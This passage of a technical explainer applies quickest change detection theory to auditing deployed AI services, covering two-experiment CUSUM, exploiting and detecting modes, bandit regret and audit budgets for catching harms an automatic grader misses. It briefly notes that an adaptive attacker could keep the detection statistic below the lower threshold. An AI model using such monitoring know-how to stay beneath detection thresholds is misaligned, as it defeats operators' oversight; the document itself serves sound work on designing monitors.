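The theorem assumes that both experiments can reveal the change. A grader that doesn't recognise a new kind of harm breaks this assumption, because its information rate is zero. The argument about the delay still holds, because the operator has to audit once the cap is reached, whatever the monitor has recorded.

The constant does become larger. In the example, a run of audits in normal operation lasts 1.9 audits on average before W falls below zero. To keep the audit fraction at α, the monitor phases between runs must average 1.9(1 − α)/α readings. After the change, each run of audits has about a 53% chance of continuing to the alarm, so the operator goes through about 0.9 more monitor phases on average, in addition to the one in progress when the change came. These phases are as long as those before the change, so the added delay grows roughly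 as 1/α.

Lubenia and Banerjee found the scale factors and caps in the next table by simulation. The delays come from the calculation above, with an alarm threshold of 6.9 and a blind monitor. The last column is for an operator who audits the same share of steps at random and ignores the monitor.

| Audit fraction | Scale factor | Cap on monitor readings | Worst-case delay | Delay with random audits |
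|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | about 18 steps | 28 steps |
| 20% | 1 | 13 or 14 | about 34 steps | 70 steps |
| 10% | 10 | 19 | about 48 steps | 140 steps |
| 1% | 100 | 200 | about 390 steps | 1,400 steps |

Even with a useless monitor, the two-experiment rule detects a change much faster than random audits do at low audit fractions, because a suspicious result leads straight to another audit. With random audits at 1%, the next audit comes 100 steps later on average, however suspicious the last result was.

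Lubenia and Banerjee's own coin-toss rule would do worse still, because it adds the monitor's readings to the alarm total. Each reading from a monitor that cannot detect the change lowers the total by 0.28 on average. If fewer than 36% of the steps are audits, the total tends to fall even after the change, so the alarm is raised only by chance.

A badly chosen scale factor can keep a good monitor from restarting audits quickly after a change. At an audit fraction of 1%, the scale factor of 100 turns a typical undershoot of 0.94 into a floor of −94. A monitor that detects the change gains 0.28 per reading, so it would need more than 300 readings to return to zero, and the cap usually comes first. With a scale factor of 10 and a cap slightly above 200, the operator would audit about as rarely in normal operation, but after a change the monitor would typically bring the audits back within about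 34 readings.

### Applying the rule to expert reviews

Suppose an audit is an expert's review of one answer. The expert finds a problem in 2% of a chatbot's answers in normal operation and in 20% after a change that the automatic grader misses entirely. With γ at one million, an expert who reviewed every answer would detect the change after about 46 reviews.

If the operator reviews 1% of answers in normal operation, the cap has to be about 130 graded answers. The average delay in detecting a change that occurs at a random moment is then about 700 answers, compared with 4,600 for random reviews at the same rate. If the operator reviews 0.1% of answers, the delays are about 6,600 and 46,000 answers. For a service with 10,000 answers a day, this lower rate means 10 expert reviews a day and a delay of 16 hours, compared with four or five days for random reviews.

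A working grader shortens the detection delay only as much as its information rate allows. Suppose the operator sets no cap but resumes reviewing after a single flag. If the grader flags 1% of answers in normal operation, the audit fraction is 1.3%. The delay is then about 600 answers with a blind grader, whose flag rate doesn't respond to the change, and about 325 with a grader whose flag rate doubles.

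The theory also assumes that each audit yields one observation before the next time step. But raising an alarm takes about 50 reviews, most of them in a row. If each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take more than eight hours. At an audit fraction of 1%, this increases the delay from under two hours to about ten. Several experts could work in parallel, but they would sometimes review answers that the rule would have skipped.

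The assumption fails for larger audits. If a full outside assessment detects a harmful change 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time, each adverse finding adds ln 90, or about 4.5, so two are enough to pass a threshold of 6.9. But Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's risk report appeared 97 days after the date it described, and two such reviews in a row would take more than six months. The rule is therefore better suited to rationing expert reviews of single answers than to scheduling outside assessments.

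Finally, as with any CUSUM, the operator has to specify in advance how often experts will find problems after the change, but this rate is usually unknown. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) extends the theory of costly experiments to handle an unknown rate.

### More levels and more behaviours

An operator may have more than two ways to examine a system, such as an automatic grader, a trained reviewer and a senior expert. For this case, Lubenia and Banerjee nest one procedure inside another. When the senior expert's results push the total below zero, the operator switches to a two-experiment procedure with the reviewer and the grader until it is time to return to the expert. The cheapest level can also be no observation.

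The weakness is that the caps multiply. If the operator uses the reviewer at most N₂ times before returning to the expert, and the grader at most N₁ times before returning to the reviewer, the worst-case delay can grow by N₂ + N₂N₁ steps. In one of the paper's examples, the best and middle experiments, which correspond to the expert and the reviewer, are each used in about half a percent of steps. There N₂ is 1.9 and N₁ is 310, so the added delay can be about 590 steps.

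An operator must also ration audits when one budget covers many behaviours. With 100 graders and enough money to run only one on each answer, spreading the answers evenly meant that a rise in flags from 1% to 2% took 470,000 answers to detect. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for monitoring many data streams, describes a better rule. The operator runs CUSUM on one behaviour until it either raises an alarm or returns to zero, then moves on to the next. This rule is exactly optimal in one Bayesian formulation.

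In the example, each visit to a normal behaviour uses only about three answers, so a full round of the 100 graders takes about 320 answers. On each visit to the changed behaviour, the operator has a 1% chance of staying with it until the alarm, so detection takes about 100 rounds. The total delay is roughly 36,000 answers, less than a tenth of 470,000.

### The cost of switching

Starting an audit can cost more than continuing one, for instance if the operator has to hire an outside team or grant it access. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling Policy for Quickest Change Detection with Observation-Switching Cost*, assign a cost to every move from one way of observing to another and limit the average cost per step before the change. Their model covers only the cost of observing, so it leaves out any loss from a switch that also makes the service worse.

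The analysis mainly covers schedules that are fixed in advance and ignore the results. To first order, the delay is then ln γ divided by the average information rate of the observations, as it is for a coin-toss schedule. If every move from one observation to the next costs the same, the operator loses nothing to first order by choosing each observation at random, regardless of the previous one. If the costs differ, the choice should depend on which observation came before, but among schedules with finite memory, looking further back brings no first-order gain.

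An operator can group audits together by making the chance of an audit depend only on whether the previous step was audited. If the operator audits a random 10% of steps, a new run of audits starts about every 11 steps. If each audit instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, with the same 10% overall, runs average 10 audits and only one starts per 100 steps. Two-experiment CUSUM at 10% starts a run about every 19 steps in the Gaussian example, because its normal runs last only 1.9 audits. Forcing longer runs would reduce the number of starts, but at the same audit fraction the gaps between runs would grow in proportion, so the next audit would come later when a change occurs just after a run ends.

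## How does two-threshold switching between exploiting and detecting work?

In Lau and Tay's model, a switch costs money but leaves the service as good as before. In many systems, though, how the operator runs the system also determines how clearly a change would show. If a chatbot passes every hard question to a human, its operator gets little evidence of whether the model still handles them well. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a trade-off between reward and detection. They propose switching between an *exploiting mode*, which gives the best service, and a *detecting mode*, which reveals a change fastest.

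### Why the best service can hide a change

A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the system is in a state s, and the operator chooses an action a. The operator receives a reward that depends on s and a, and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. An operator who knows the rewards and probabilities can compute the policy with the highest expected reward.

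In Banerjee and colleagues' version, the probabilities switch from T₀ to T₁ at an unknown change point. The operator wants the largest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge 0}\beta^k R_k\Bigr],$$

where R_k is the reward at step k and β, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each move to a new state is an observation with the likelihood ratio T₁/T₀, so CUSUM and its relatives still work. But the information rate now depends on the policy π:

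$$I_\pi=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln\frac{T_1(s_{k-1},a_{k-1},s_k)}{T_0(s_{k-1},a_{k-1},s_k)}\quad\text{after the change.}$$

To first order, the detection delay is ln γ / I_π, and the policy that earns the most may have a low I_π.

Suppose a shop's daily demand averages two units until a change makes every number from 0 to 20 equally likely. Before the change, the cheapest policy is to stock only a few units. But if the shop stocks five and sells out, the owner can't tell whether customers wanted five units or fifteen. Selling out is about 14 times as likely after the change as before it. With 20 units in stock, the owner could see that demand was exactly 15, which is about 14 million times as likely after the change.

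### Three policies, two thresholds

Banerjee and colleagues combine three policies. One, π₀, earns the most before the change, and another, π₁, earns the most after it. The most informative policy, π_KL, is to take whichever action has the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence in the current state:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{KL}}(s)=\arg\max_a\ \sum_{s'}T_1(s,a,s')\,\ln\frac{T_1(s,a,s')}{T_0(s,a,s')}.$$

The operator fixes an alarm threshold A and a *lower threshold* B, and proceeds as follows.

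1. Start in exploiting mode, with the statistic S at zero.
2. After each move, update S with Shiryaev's formula, where ρ is the probability that the change comes at the next step:

$$S_n=\frac{1+S_{n-1}}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{T_1(s_{n-1},a_{n-1},s_n)}{T_0(s_{n-1},a_{n-1},s_n)}.$$

3. While S is at most B, use π₀.
4. While S is between B and A, use π_KL. If S falls back to B or below, return to π₀.
5. Once S exceeds A, switch to π₁ for good.

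An operator without a prior for the change can use the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic or CUSUM instead.

Setting B equal to A removes the detecting mode and leaves ordinary detection with one threshold. Setting B to zero keeps the system in the detecting mode constantly, because S is positive from the first observation on. With CUSUM, B would have to be below zero to do this, because the statistic returns to zero in normal operation. Between these extremes, a higher B preserves more normal service but starts the detecting mode later. Banerjee and colleagues treat both thresholds as parameters to tune for the highest total reward.

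Evidence gathered while exploiting counts towards the alarm, unlike in Lubenia and Banerjee's two-experiment rule. This speeds up detection after a change, but it also means a wrong model of normal service can cause false alarms.

The most informative policy is also short-sighted, because it selects each action based only on how informative the next observation will be. An action that reveals a lot now may lead to a state where later actions reveal little. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* notes that this selection method can be suboptimal when one action changes the effect of later ones.

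### The inventory experiment

Banerjee and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated warehouse with room for N units. Ordering a unit costs 1, holding one costs 5 per step and losing a sale costs p. Demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 before the change and a uniform distribution afterwards. The change has a 1% chance of happening at each step until it occurs. The costs in the table are averages over 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, with β set to 0.99.

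The oracle knows the change point and switches from π₀ to π₁ at exactly that point. The excess is the one-threshold policy's cost minus the oracle's. The last column is the highest information rate divided by the information rate of π₀.

| N | p | Oracle | One threshold | Two thresholds | POMDP solver | Excess removed by the second threshold | Ratio of information rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
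| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 4,688 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 | 5,144 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 5,325 | 40% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 2,677 | 37% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,445 | 2,902 | 2,728 | 2,876 | 38% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 3,020 | 29% | 1.1 |

The two-threshold policy's costs were still 8% to 22% above the oracle's. Some improvement over one threshold was inevitable, because the researchers tuned both policies for the lowest cost and the one-threshold policy is the special case where B equals A. The size of the improvement is more informative, but they report no margins of error.

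The second threshold helped most where π₀ was least informative compared with π_KL, as the theory predicts. But faster detection can't be the whole explanation, because in the last row the second threshold removed 29% of the excess even though π_KL's information rate is only 7% higher than π₀'s.

The detecting mode probably also protected the warehouse from lost sales. A fuller warehouse reveals more about demand, so the most informative policy is to keep it full. If demand after the change is uniform between 0 and N, the standard formula for such problems gives nearly the same policy for π₁, which is to keep the warehouse full or one unit short. An operator who entered the detecting mode after the change was therefore following nearly the best policy before any alarm. Few AI services would have this advantage, because test prompts and expert reviews help detect harm but don't prevent it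 unless the operator withholds answers until someone has checked them.

Changes are also unusually quick to detect in this experiment. In the first row, the information rate is 2.56 per step for π₀ and 8.45 for π_KL, so even with γ at one million, the first-order delays would be about five and two steps, respectively. Detecting the rise in the grader's flag rate from 1% to 2% takes about 3,500 answers, so a more informative mode could save far more time there.

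The POMDP solver in the table treats the whole problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden, in this case whether the change has happened. The exact solution would be at least as good as any two-threshold policy, but computing it is usually impractical. Banerjee and colleagues used an approximate solver, which took much more computing and had costs 2% to 7% higher than the two-threshold policy's. In two of the six settings it did worse than even a single threshold, so it was clearly not optimal, and beating it doesn't show that the two-threshold policy is close to the best possible. Comparison with the oracle doesn't settle this either, because the oracle knows the change point, which no real operator does.

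Discounting losses from the start gives more weight to those before the change than to those after it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which they limited the loss if the change never comes and measured the loss if it comes at the first step. With N = 20 and p = 200, two thresholds again did better than one.

Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, tested a controller without a detecting mode on a similar inventory problem. Its costs were within about 3.4% of those of an oracle that sees the change, whereas the costs of Banerjee and colleagues' one-threshold policy were 12% to 38% above the oracle's. Much of the difference probably comes from how costs are totaled. Dahlin and colleagues set β at 0.999, so steps long before and after the change make up more of the total, and a few expensive steps around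 the change matter less. An operator can't infer from either result how much a detecting mode would help in another system.

### The three modes in an AI service

Banerjee and colleagues did not write about AI safety audits, but their three policies have natural counterparts in a chatbot service.

| Statistic | Mode | Warehouse | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most B | Exploiting | Small stock | Normal operation, with an automatic grader scoring live answers |
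| Between B and A | Detecting | Full warehouse | Test prompts and expert review of live answers |
| Above A | After the alarm | Full or nearly full warehouse | Restricted fallback, such as an older model or no medical advice, during a full audit |

This example uses the grader whose flags rise from 1% to 2%. In the detecting mode, an expert reviews every answer and finds problems in 2% of them before the change and 20% after it. The operator uses CUSUM with an alarm threshold of 13.8. The figures below are approximate and exclude the time reviews take.

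| Lower threshold B | Share of answers reviewed before the change | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (always detecting) | 100% | 46 answers |
| 1 | 1% | 330 answers |
| 3 | 0.1% | 850 answers |
| 13.8 (no detecting mode) | 0% | 3,500 answers |

With B at 3, the reviews usually start only after a cluster of five or more flags. At 10,000 answers a day, experts review about ten answers a day before the change, and the delay falls from over eight hours to about two.

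Slow reviewing would again undo much of that gain, since one expert taking ten minutes per review would need six hours for the roughly 36 reviews required after the change. The detecting mode also depends on the grader to start it, so if the change didn't affect the flags, the delay with B at 3 would be about 13,000 answers.

Some informative tests use so few resources that the operator can run them all the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that requested a single word fragment every hour from each of 189 services at 10 providers for more than four months. The test found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. The paper reports replies from two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, and neither would share details. Because such tests put almost no load on a service, they belong in the exploiting mode. The detecting mode is for measures that users would notice, such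 as holding answers for review, or that are too expensive to run every day.

The warehouse manager never leaves π₁, because the model allows for only one change. A chatbot's operator could return to normal service if the audit found nothing wrong, which makes a false alarm much cheaper. Dahlin and colleagues work out how much delay a false alarm is worth when there is no return:

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\text{extra cost per step of using }\pi_1\text{ before the change}}{\text{extra cost per step of using }\pi_0\text{ after it}}.$$

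The operator then minimises the average delay plus λ times the probability of a false alarm. If a change comes every 500 days on average, and a day of needless fallback is a tenth as bad as a day of undetected harm, a false alarm is as bad as 50 days of delay. If an audit restores normal service after five days, the lost service is only as bad as half a day of delay, but the operator also has to add the price of the audit.

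### Filling the gaps

Banerjee and colleagues' model has no separate cost for an audit and no limit on false alarms. An operator can subtract the cost of auditing from the reward whenever the detecting mode is on. An operator who uses the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic can also limit false alarms by setting A to γ. This still guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ, however often the operator switches modes, provided that the model of normal operation is accurate in both.

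Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, include both limits in their formulation of the problem. They study factories and similar plants whose controller receives sensor readings over a network. An attacker replaces the readings with fake ones that look statistically normal. To expose the fakes, the operator can add a "watermark", a small random signal, to the control commands. The watermark affects real readings but not fake ones. However, it also makes the plant run less efficiently.

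The aim is to minimise the average delay while limiting both the probability of a false alarm and the average number of watermarked steps before an attack. The solution again has two thresholds, this time on the probability that an attack has begun. The operator adds the watermark when this probability exceeds the lower threshold and declares an attack when it exceeds the upper one.

In simulations, this policy cut the extra control cost by about 99% compared with constant watermarking, but took about 35% longer on average to detect attacks at the same false alarm rate. The operator used the watermark about 50 times as often after an attack as before it. The policy also detected attacks sooner than a periodic watermark with the same extra control cost, because a fixed schedule doesn't change when an attack is suspected. It also outpaced a weak, constant watermark with the same extra control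 cost, because short, strong bursts provided information at a higher rate when it mattered.

Neither Banerjee and colleagues nor Naha and colleagues prove that two thresholds are optimal. Naha and colleagues found the two-threshold pattern numerically, and in some extreme cases the best policy had one threshold or three. Banerjee and Veeravalli had already found a three-threshold case in the simpler problem of deciding when to take observations, but that case had a 70% chance of a change at every step, which operators of deployed models are unlikely to face.

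Proofs that threshold policies are optimal exist for simpler problems, in which observing costs money but doesn't affect the system. *A quickest detection problem with an observation cost* (2015) proves that two thresholds are optimal for a signal in continuous time, under conditions on the parameters. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) covers an operator who can choose among several waiting times before the next measurement. The best policy has a series of thresholds, and the operator measures more often as a change becomes more probable. Dahlin and colleagues study actions that affect the system, but they prove a threshold rule only for the final switch from π₀ to π₁. The best threshold depends on the current state, and the proof uses an approximation of the total cost.

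Unknown models are a bigger obstacle for AI services. An operator who doesn't know T₁ can't compute the statistic or the most informative action. Banerjee and colleagues suggest using the generalised likelihood ratio and choosing the action that is most informative in the worst case, but they did not test this. Under Lau and Tay's two-threshold rule for this situation, the operator follows a fixed schedule of observations below the lower threshold and, above it, uses the latest data to choose what to observe next.

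Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, assume that the operator can list the possible changes. At each step the operator uses a window of recent observations to estimate which change is most likely, then takes the action most informative about that change. Occasional random actions keep the estimate from getting stuck. As γ grows, the worst-case delay approaches ln γ divided by the highest information rate available for the actual change, as if the operator had known in advance which change would occur. This result requires the random actions to be rare. If the operator took them a fixed 10% of the time, the delay would be about 11% longer. The model contains no reward, so the operator in effect stays in the detecting mode.

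*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) goes further and assumes that the operator knows neither model. A learning algorithm runs the system and improves by trial and error. At regular intervals, a "probing episode" of random actions replaces it, and the results are used only to detect changes. After an alarm, the learning algorithm restarts from scratch. On ten simulated benchmarks of 50,000 episodes each, this method earned more reward than every method it was compared with, even with hundreds of changes. The theoretical guarantees require changes to be far enough apart and random actions to reach every relevant state often enough. The method did well even though most of the experiments violated these conditions.

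Between alarms, the probing follows a fixed timetable, so a suspicious result doesn't lead to more probing, as it would with two thresholds. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, instead let the learning algorithm guide the exploration in a simpler setting of repeated choices between options with unknown pay-offs, which shortened the detection delay and improved performance. But an operator could hardly give a chatbot's users random answers, so the probing would have to use test prompts.

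None of this work includes an attacker who reacts to the detector. The attacker in Naha and colleagues' work knows the plant and its controller in detail but produces fake readings by the same rule whatever the operator does. Someone attacking an AI service could adapt to the thresholds and try to keep the statistic below B.

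## What does detection cost in lost performance?

Detection has a price even when nobody is trying to evade it. Researchers usually measure that price as *regret*, the gap between what an operator earned and what the operator could have earned by making the best choice at every step. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, define it for the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice that takes its name from slot machines. At each of T steps, the operator picks one of n options and observes a random reward from that option only. The average rewards change at N unknown times. If μₜ* is the highest average reward on offer at step t and μₜ is the average reward of the chosen option, the regret is

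$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t^*-\mu_t)\Bigr].$$

### Where the regret comes from

Huang and colleagues combine a change detector with an ordinary bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which option gives the highest reward. On a small fraction α of steps, the operator ignores the algorithm and tries all the options in turn, which is called *forced exploration*. When the detector raises an alarm, the algorithm discards everything it has learned and starts again.

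Forced exploration wastes steps on inferior options whether or not anything changes. After a change, the operator keeps choosing the option that used to be best until the alarm goes off. After a false alarm, the algorithm discards knowledge that was still correct, and after any alarm it needs time to relearn which option is best. In *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) separate the loss from relearning from the other losses by comparing the operator with an oracle that runs the same algorithm but knows when to restart it. The difference, which they call excess regret, is the performance lost to exploring and detecting.

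More exploration means a shorter delay. If the detector needs m observations of an option, and forced exploration supplies one every n/α steps, the delay is at most about nm/α steps. With C as the largest possible loss in one step, exploration and delay together cost at most about

$$C\Bigl(\alpha T+\frac{N\,n\,m}{\alpha}\Bigr),$$

which is smallest at α = √(nNm/T). If changes become four times as frequent, the best α doubles, and so does the loss. In their proof, Huang and colleagues count a false alarm or a missed change as ruining the whole run. They therefore make the chance of either smaller than 1/T, which is affordable because m grows only with the logarithm of T.

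### A change in an option nobody uses

Suppose a chatbot's operator can send medical questions to model A, which satisfies 70% of users, or to model B, which satisfies 60%. The operator sends them all to A. If A gets worse, the operator can detect it from users' ratings with no extra loss of performance. But if B's developer improves it so that it satisfies 80%, the operator's observations have the same distribution as before, so the information rate D is zero and no detector can find the change. To detect it, the operator has to send some questions to B, and before the improvement each of these reduces the expected number of satisfied users by 0.1.

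Programs that route prompts between language models have this problem. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router for models whose prices differ by a factor of up to 530. The router observes answer quality only for the model it picks, and providers change their models without notice. The longer a model goes unused, the more uncertain the router's estimate of its quality becomes, until the model is worth trying again. A cap on this uncertainty keeps the router from returning to expensive models without regard to the budget.

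An operator who serves answers without auditing them learns nothing about a harm that the automatic grader misses, just as one who sends every question to A learns nothing about B.

### Low regret in calm periods has a price

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that an operator can't avoid this loss through clever timing. In the example, each question sent to the improved B adds about 0.09 of evidence, so the improvement begins to be distinguishable from chance after about ten tries. The table shows the results over one million questions if the operator spaces the tries evenly.

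| Tries of B if nothing changes | Regret if nothing changes | Questions until ten tries | Regret before B's improvement stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The product of the two regrets is 100,000 in every row. Spreading the tries unevenly doesn't help in the worst case. Garivier and Moulines divide the T steps into equal periods and let the neglected option become the best one during a single period chosen at random. An operator who tries the option rarely will have few tries in most periods, too few to notice the difference. The average regret with such a change is therefore at least

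$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{change}}[R_T]\ \ge\ b\,\frac{T}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{calm}}[R_T]},$$

where the constant b depends on the size of the change but not on T. The larger of the two regrets can't be smaller than √(bT).

Some popular algorithms perform well when nothing changes but can do badly after a change. UCB ("upper confidence bound"), for example, picks the option with the highest plausible average reward. When nothing changes, it tries inferior options only about log T times, which is close to ideal. But because it tries them so rarely, some changes would lead to regret of at least order T/log T, which is almost as bad as never adapting.

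Forced exploration alone would not fix UCB, because an operator has to discard or discount old observations as well as collect new ones. Garivier and Moulines simulated 10,000 steps in which one of three options improved at step 3,000 and fell back at step 5,000. UCB reacted quickly to the improvement because its estimate of that option was still uncertain. When the option fell back, UCB was using it all the time, but the old good results kept its average high, and UCB took a very long time to return to the best option.

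The √T bound assumes a fixed number of changes. If changes occur at a steady rate λ per step, regret grows in proportion to T, and the operator can only aim to keep the loss per step low. Garivier and Moulines' guarantees for their algorithms, which discount or drop old observations, imply that this loss is at most roughly √λ, up to a logarithmic factor.

Limited feedback makes the problem harder. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) studies an operator who chooses at every step but observes only Q of the T rewards. For a given amount of drift in the rewards, the paper proves that worst-case regret is at least of order T/Q^{1/3}. Observing one reward in 100 instead of all of them therefore multiplies this lower bound by about 4.6. Any expense of observing rewards is extra, because the regret doesn't include it.

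### What detection-augmented bandits achieve

Huang and colleagues prove that their procedure's regret is at most of order √(nNT log T). This is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, since any procedure's worst-case regret is at least of order √(nNT). That lower bound applies even to an operator who knows when the changes happen, because telling nearly equal options apart takes time. Huang and colleagues suspect that having to react to unknown changes limits performance more, which would mean that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is sometimes higher than this bound.

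The upper bound holds only if changes are of at least some minimum size and at least about √(T log T) steps apart. In a run of one million steps, that is roughly 3,700 steps, times a constant that depends on the size of the change. The operator doesn't need to know N, because the procedure increases the share of forced exploration after each alarm.

In simulations with five options and 100,000 steps, the advantage depended on how often the rewards changed.

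| Average steps between changes | Regret of UCB without detection | Lowest regret with detection |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17,044 | 12,808 |
| 316 | 13,877 | 6,191 |
| 10,197 | 7,563 | 972 |

When changes came every 32 steps, the procedures detected at most 6% of them but still lowered the regret by a quarter. A missed change also did less damage than assumed in the proof. When changes were more than 1,000 steps apart on average, a procedure that missed one usually missed only two or three in a row before it detected another.

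The evidence for forced exploration itself is weaker. In 20 runs of ten million steps, regret averaged 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it, but the standard deviations were 3,531 and 6,533, so the difference could be due to chance. The average detection delay was 35 steps in both cases, and rounds of forced exploration were at least 3,000 steps apart, so most alarms must have come from the algorithm's ordinary choices. The simulation had few changes that only forced exploration could reveal, and those changes matter most for a harm the grader misses.

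Gerogiannis and colleagues extend the theory to many other kinds of bandit problem, including those in which each request has a context, such as the topic of a prompt. One theorem covers them all, under similar conditions on the size and spacing of changes. The operator only has to explore enough options for any relevant change to show. If each choice reveals three of twelve items, four choices can cover all twelve. But if a change affects only a topic that makes up one prompt in 1,000, the operator needs at least 1,000 times as many prompts to collect the same evidence, unless test prompts can stand in for real ones.

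The detection-based method also did well when rewards drifted slowly instead of jumping. At the slowest drift tested, a method that continually discounts old data had 3.4 and 7.3 times as much regret as the detection-based method in two of the three settings. With faster drift, the discounting method had less regret in two of the three, because the detection-based method's estimates went out of date before its detector had enough evidence to trigger a restart.

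MASTER, an earlier general method, was claimed to achieve near-optimal regret without knowing how often changes occur. In their work on DARLING, Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in MASTER's proof that they believe cannot be fixed. They also calculate that MASTER's detector could not go off before about 10¹⁹ episodes in standard reinforcement learning problems. Li and Li's algorithm builds on MASTER's scheduling method, so its guarantee needs rechecking, but their lower bound does not depend on any algorithm.

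### When ordinary operation reveals the change

Regret can be far lower if the best service also reveals every change that matters. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) proves this for a controller that tries to keep a system's output at zero despite random disturbances. The right controller cancels everything predictable and leaves only the disturbance, so the average squared output equals the disturbance's variance σ². After a change, the old controller no longer cancels everything predictable, so the average squared output rises to at least σ² + Δ. The alarm goes off when the average of recent squared outputs reaches σ² + Δ/2.

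The operator doesn't need a separate detecting mode. Experiments with random inputs are necessary only at the start and after each alarm, to learn how the system now behaves. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps and N changes is at most of order

$$(N+1)\,\ln\frac{T+1}{\delta}.$$

If a run lengthens from one million to 100 million steps, √T grows tenfold but ln T grows by only a third.

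The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. The disturbances must be independent and bounded, and the operator must know their variance, the range of possible systems and the minimum rise Δ. Changes must be far enough apart for the operator to detect one and relearn the system before the next. The controller's inputs must also be strong enough to do the cancelling. The theorem doesn't cover hidden or arbitrarily weak changes.

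This detector misses changes that leave the right controller the same, but those changes are harmless because regret depends on the same output that the detector measures. An automatic grader can also miss changes that harm users.

### How many interactions should an operator audit?

The balance between exploration and delay leads to a simple budget for audits. Suppose ordinary operation reveals nothing about the harm, and the operator audits a random share α of interactions at a price of c each. A change comes with probability λ per interaction and then does harm worth L per interaction until the operator detects and fixes it. Detection takes m = ln γ / D audited observations, or m/α interactions. The average cost per interaction is then about

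$$\alpha c+\frac{\lambda L m}{\alpha}.$$

The first term is the price of auditing, and the second is the harm done before the alarm. The sum is smallest when the two are equal:

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda L m}{c}},\qquad \text{cost}=2\sqrt{c\,\lambda L m}.$$

This is the bandit formula again, with λ in place of N/T and separate prices for exploring and for delay.

Suppose that auditing an interaction costs $5, a change occurs once in ten million interactions, and each interaction after the change does $0.10 of harm. If audits find problems in 1% of interactions before the change and 2% after it, and γ is one million audits, then m is about 3,500. The operator should audit about 0.26% of interactions. The delay is about 1.3 million interactions, and the total cost is about 2.6 cents per interaction, half from audits and half from harm. A service with 10,000 interactions a day would run 26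 audits a day and have a delay of more than four months.

Shortening the four months of undetected harm would be expensive. To cut the delay to two weeks, the operator would have to audit about 2.5% of interactions, at more than 12 cents per interaction.

Better information lowers the cost more. With the expert reviews considered earlier, which find problems in 2% of answers before a change and 20% after it, m is only 46. The best audit fraction falls to 0.03%, the delay to about 150,000 interactions and the cost to 0.3 cents. Two-experiment CUSUM, which follows up a suspicious review with another one, would reduce the cost to about 0.1 cents. If a free grader could detect the original rise from 1% to 2% by checking every live answer, the harm before an alarm would average less than 0.01 cents per interaction. Most of the 2.6 cents therefore arises because the change stays hidden in normal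 operation.

### Random reviews against a calendar

The alternative is a thorough audit of the whole system at fixed intervals. Let each audit cost K and always find a change if there is one. With I interactions between audits, a change goes undetected for I/2 interactions on average, so the cost per interaction is about

$$\frac{K}{I}+\frac{\lambda L I}{2},\qquad\text{smallest at}\quad I=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\lambda L}},\quad\text{where the cost is}\quad\sqrt{2K\lambda L}.$$

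Reliability engineers use the same kind of calculation to schedule machine inspections. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) describes a method that weighs the cost of inspection and replacement against downtime until the next inspection, and recalculates the interval each time from the age of the components. An AI operator could likewise shorten the interval after a major update.

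Developers rarely publish the price of a single audit, so this example uses an invented K of $50,000. The best interval is then about 3.2 million interactions, and the cost is about 3.2 cents per interaction. At 10,000 interactions a day, the operator would audit every 316 days, close to the yearly schedule in Illinois.

Random reviews appear to be cheaper, at 2.6 cents. They cost less whenever K is greater than 2cm, which is $35,000 here. The rate of change λ and the harm L cancel out when the two formulas are compared, so an operator could choose between the methods without knowing λ or L.

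But this comparison leaves out the full audit that must follow an alarm. Each real change therefore costs another $50,000, which adds λK, or 0.5 cents per interaction. False alarms also trigger needless audits. One occurs every γ reviews on average, which effectively raises the price of each review from c to c + K/γ. With γ at one million, this adds only 5 cents to the $5 price. The total for random reviews is about 3.2 cents per interaction, the same as for the calendar.

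The next table changes one input at a time. It includes the cost of the full audits that follow real and false alarms, and all costs are in cents per interaction.
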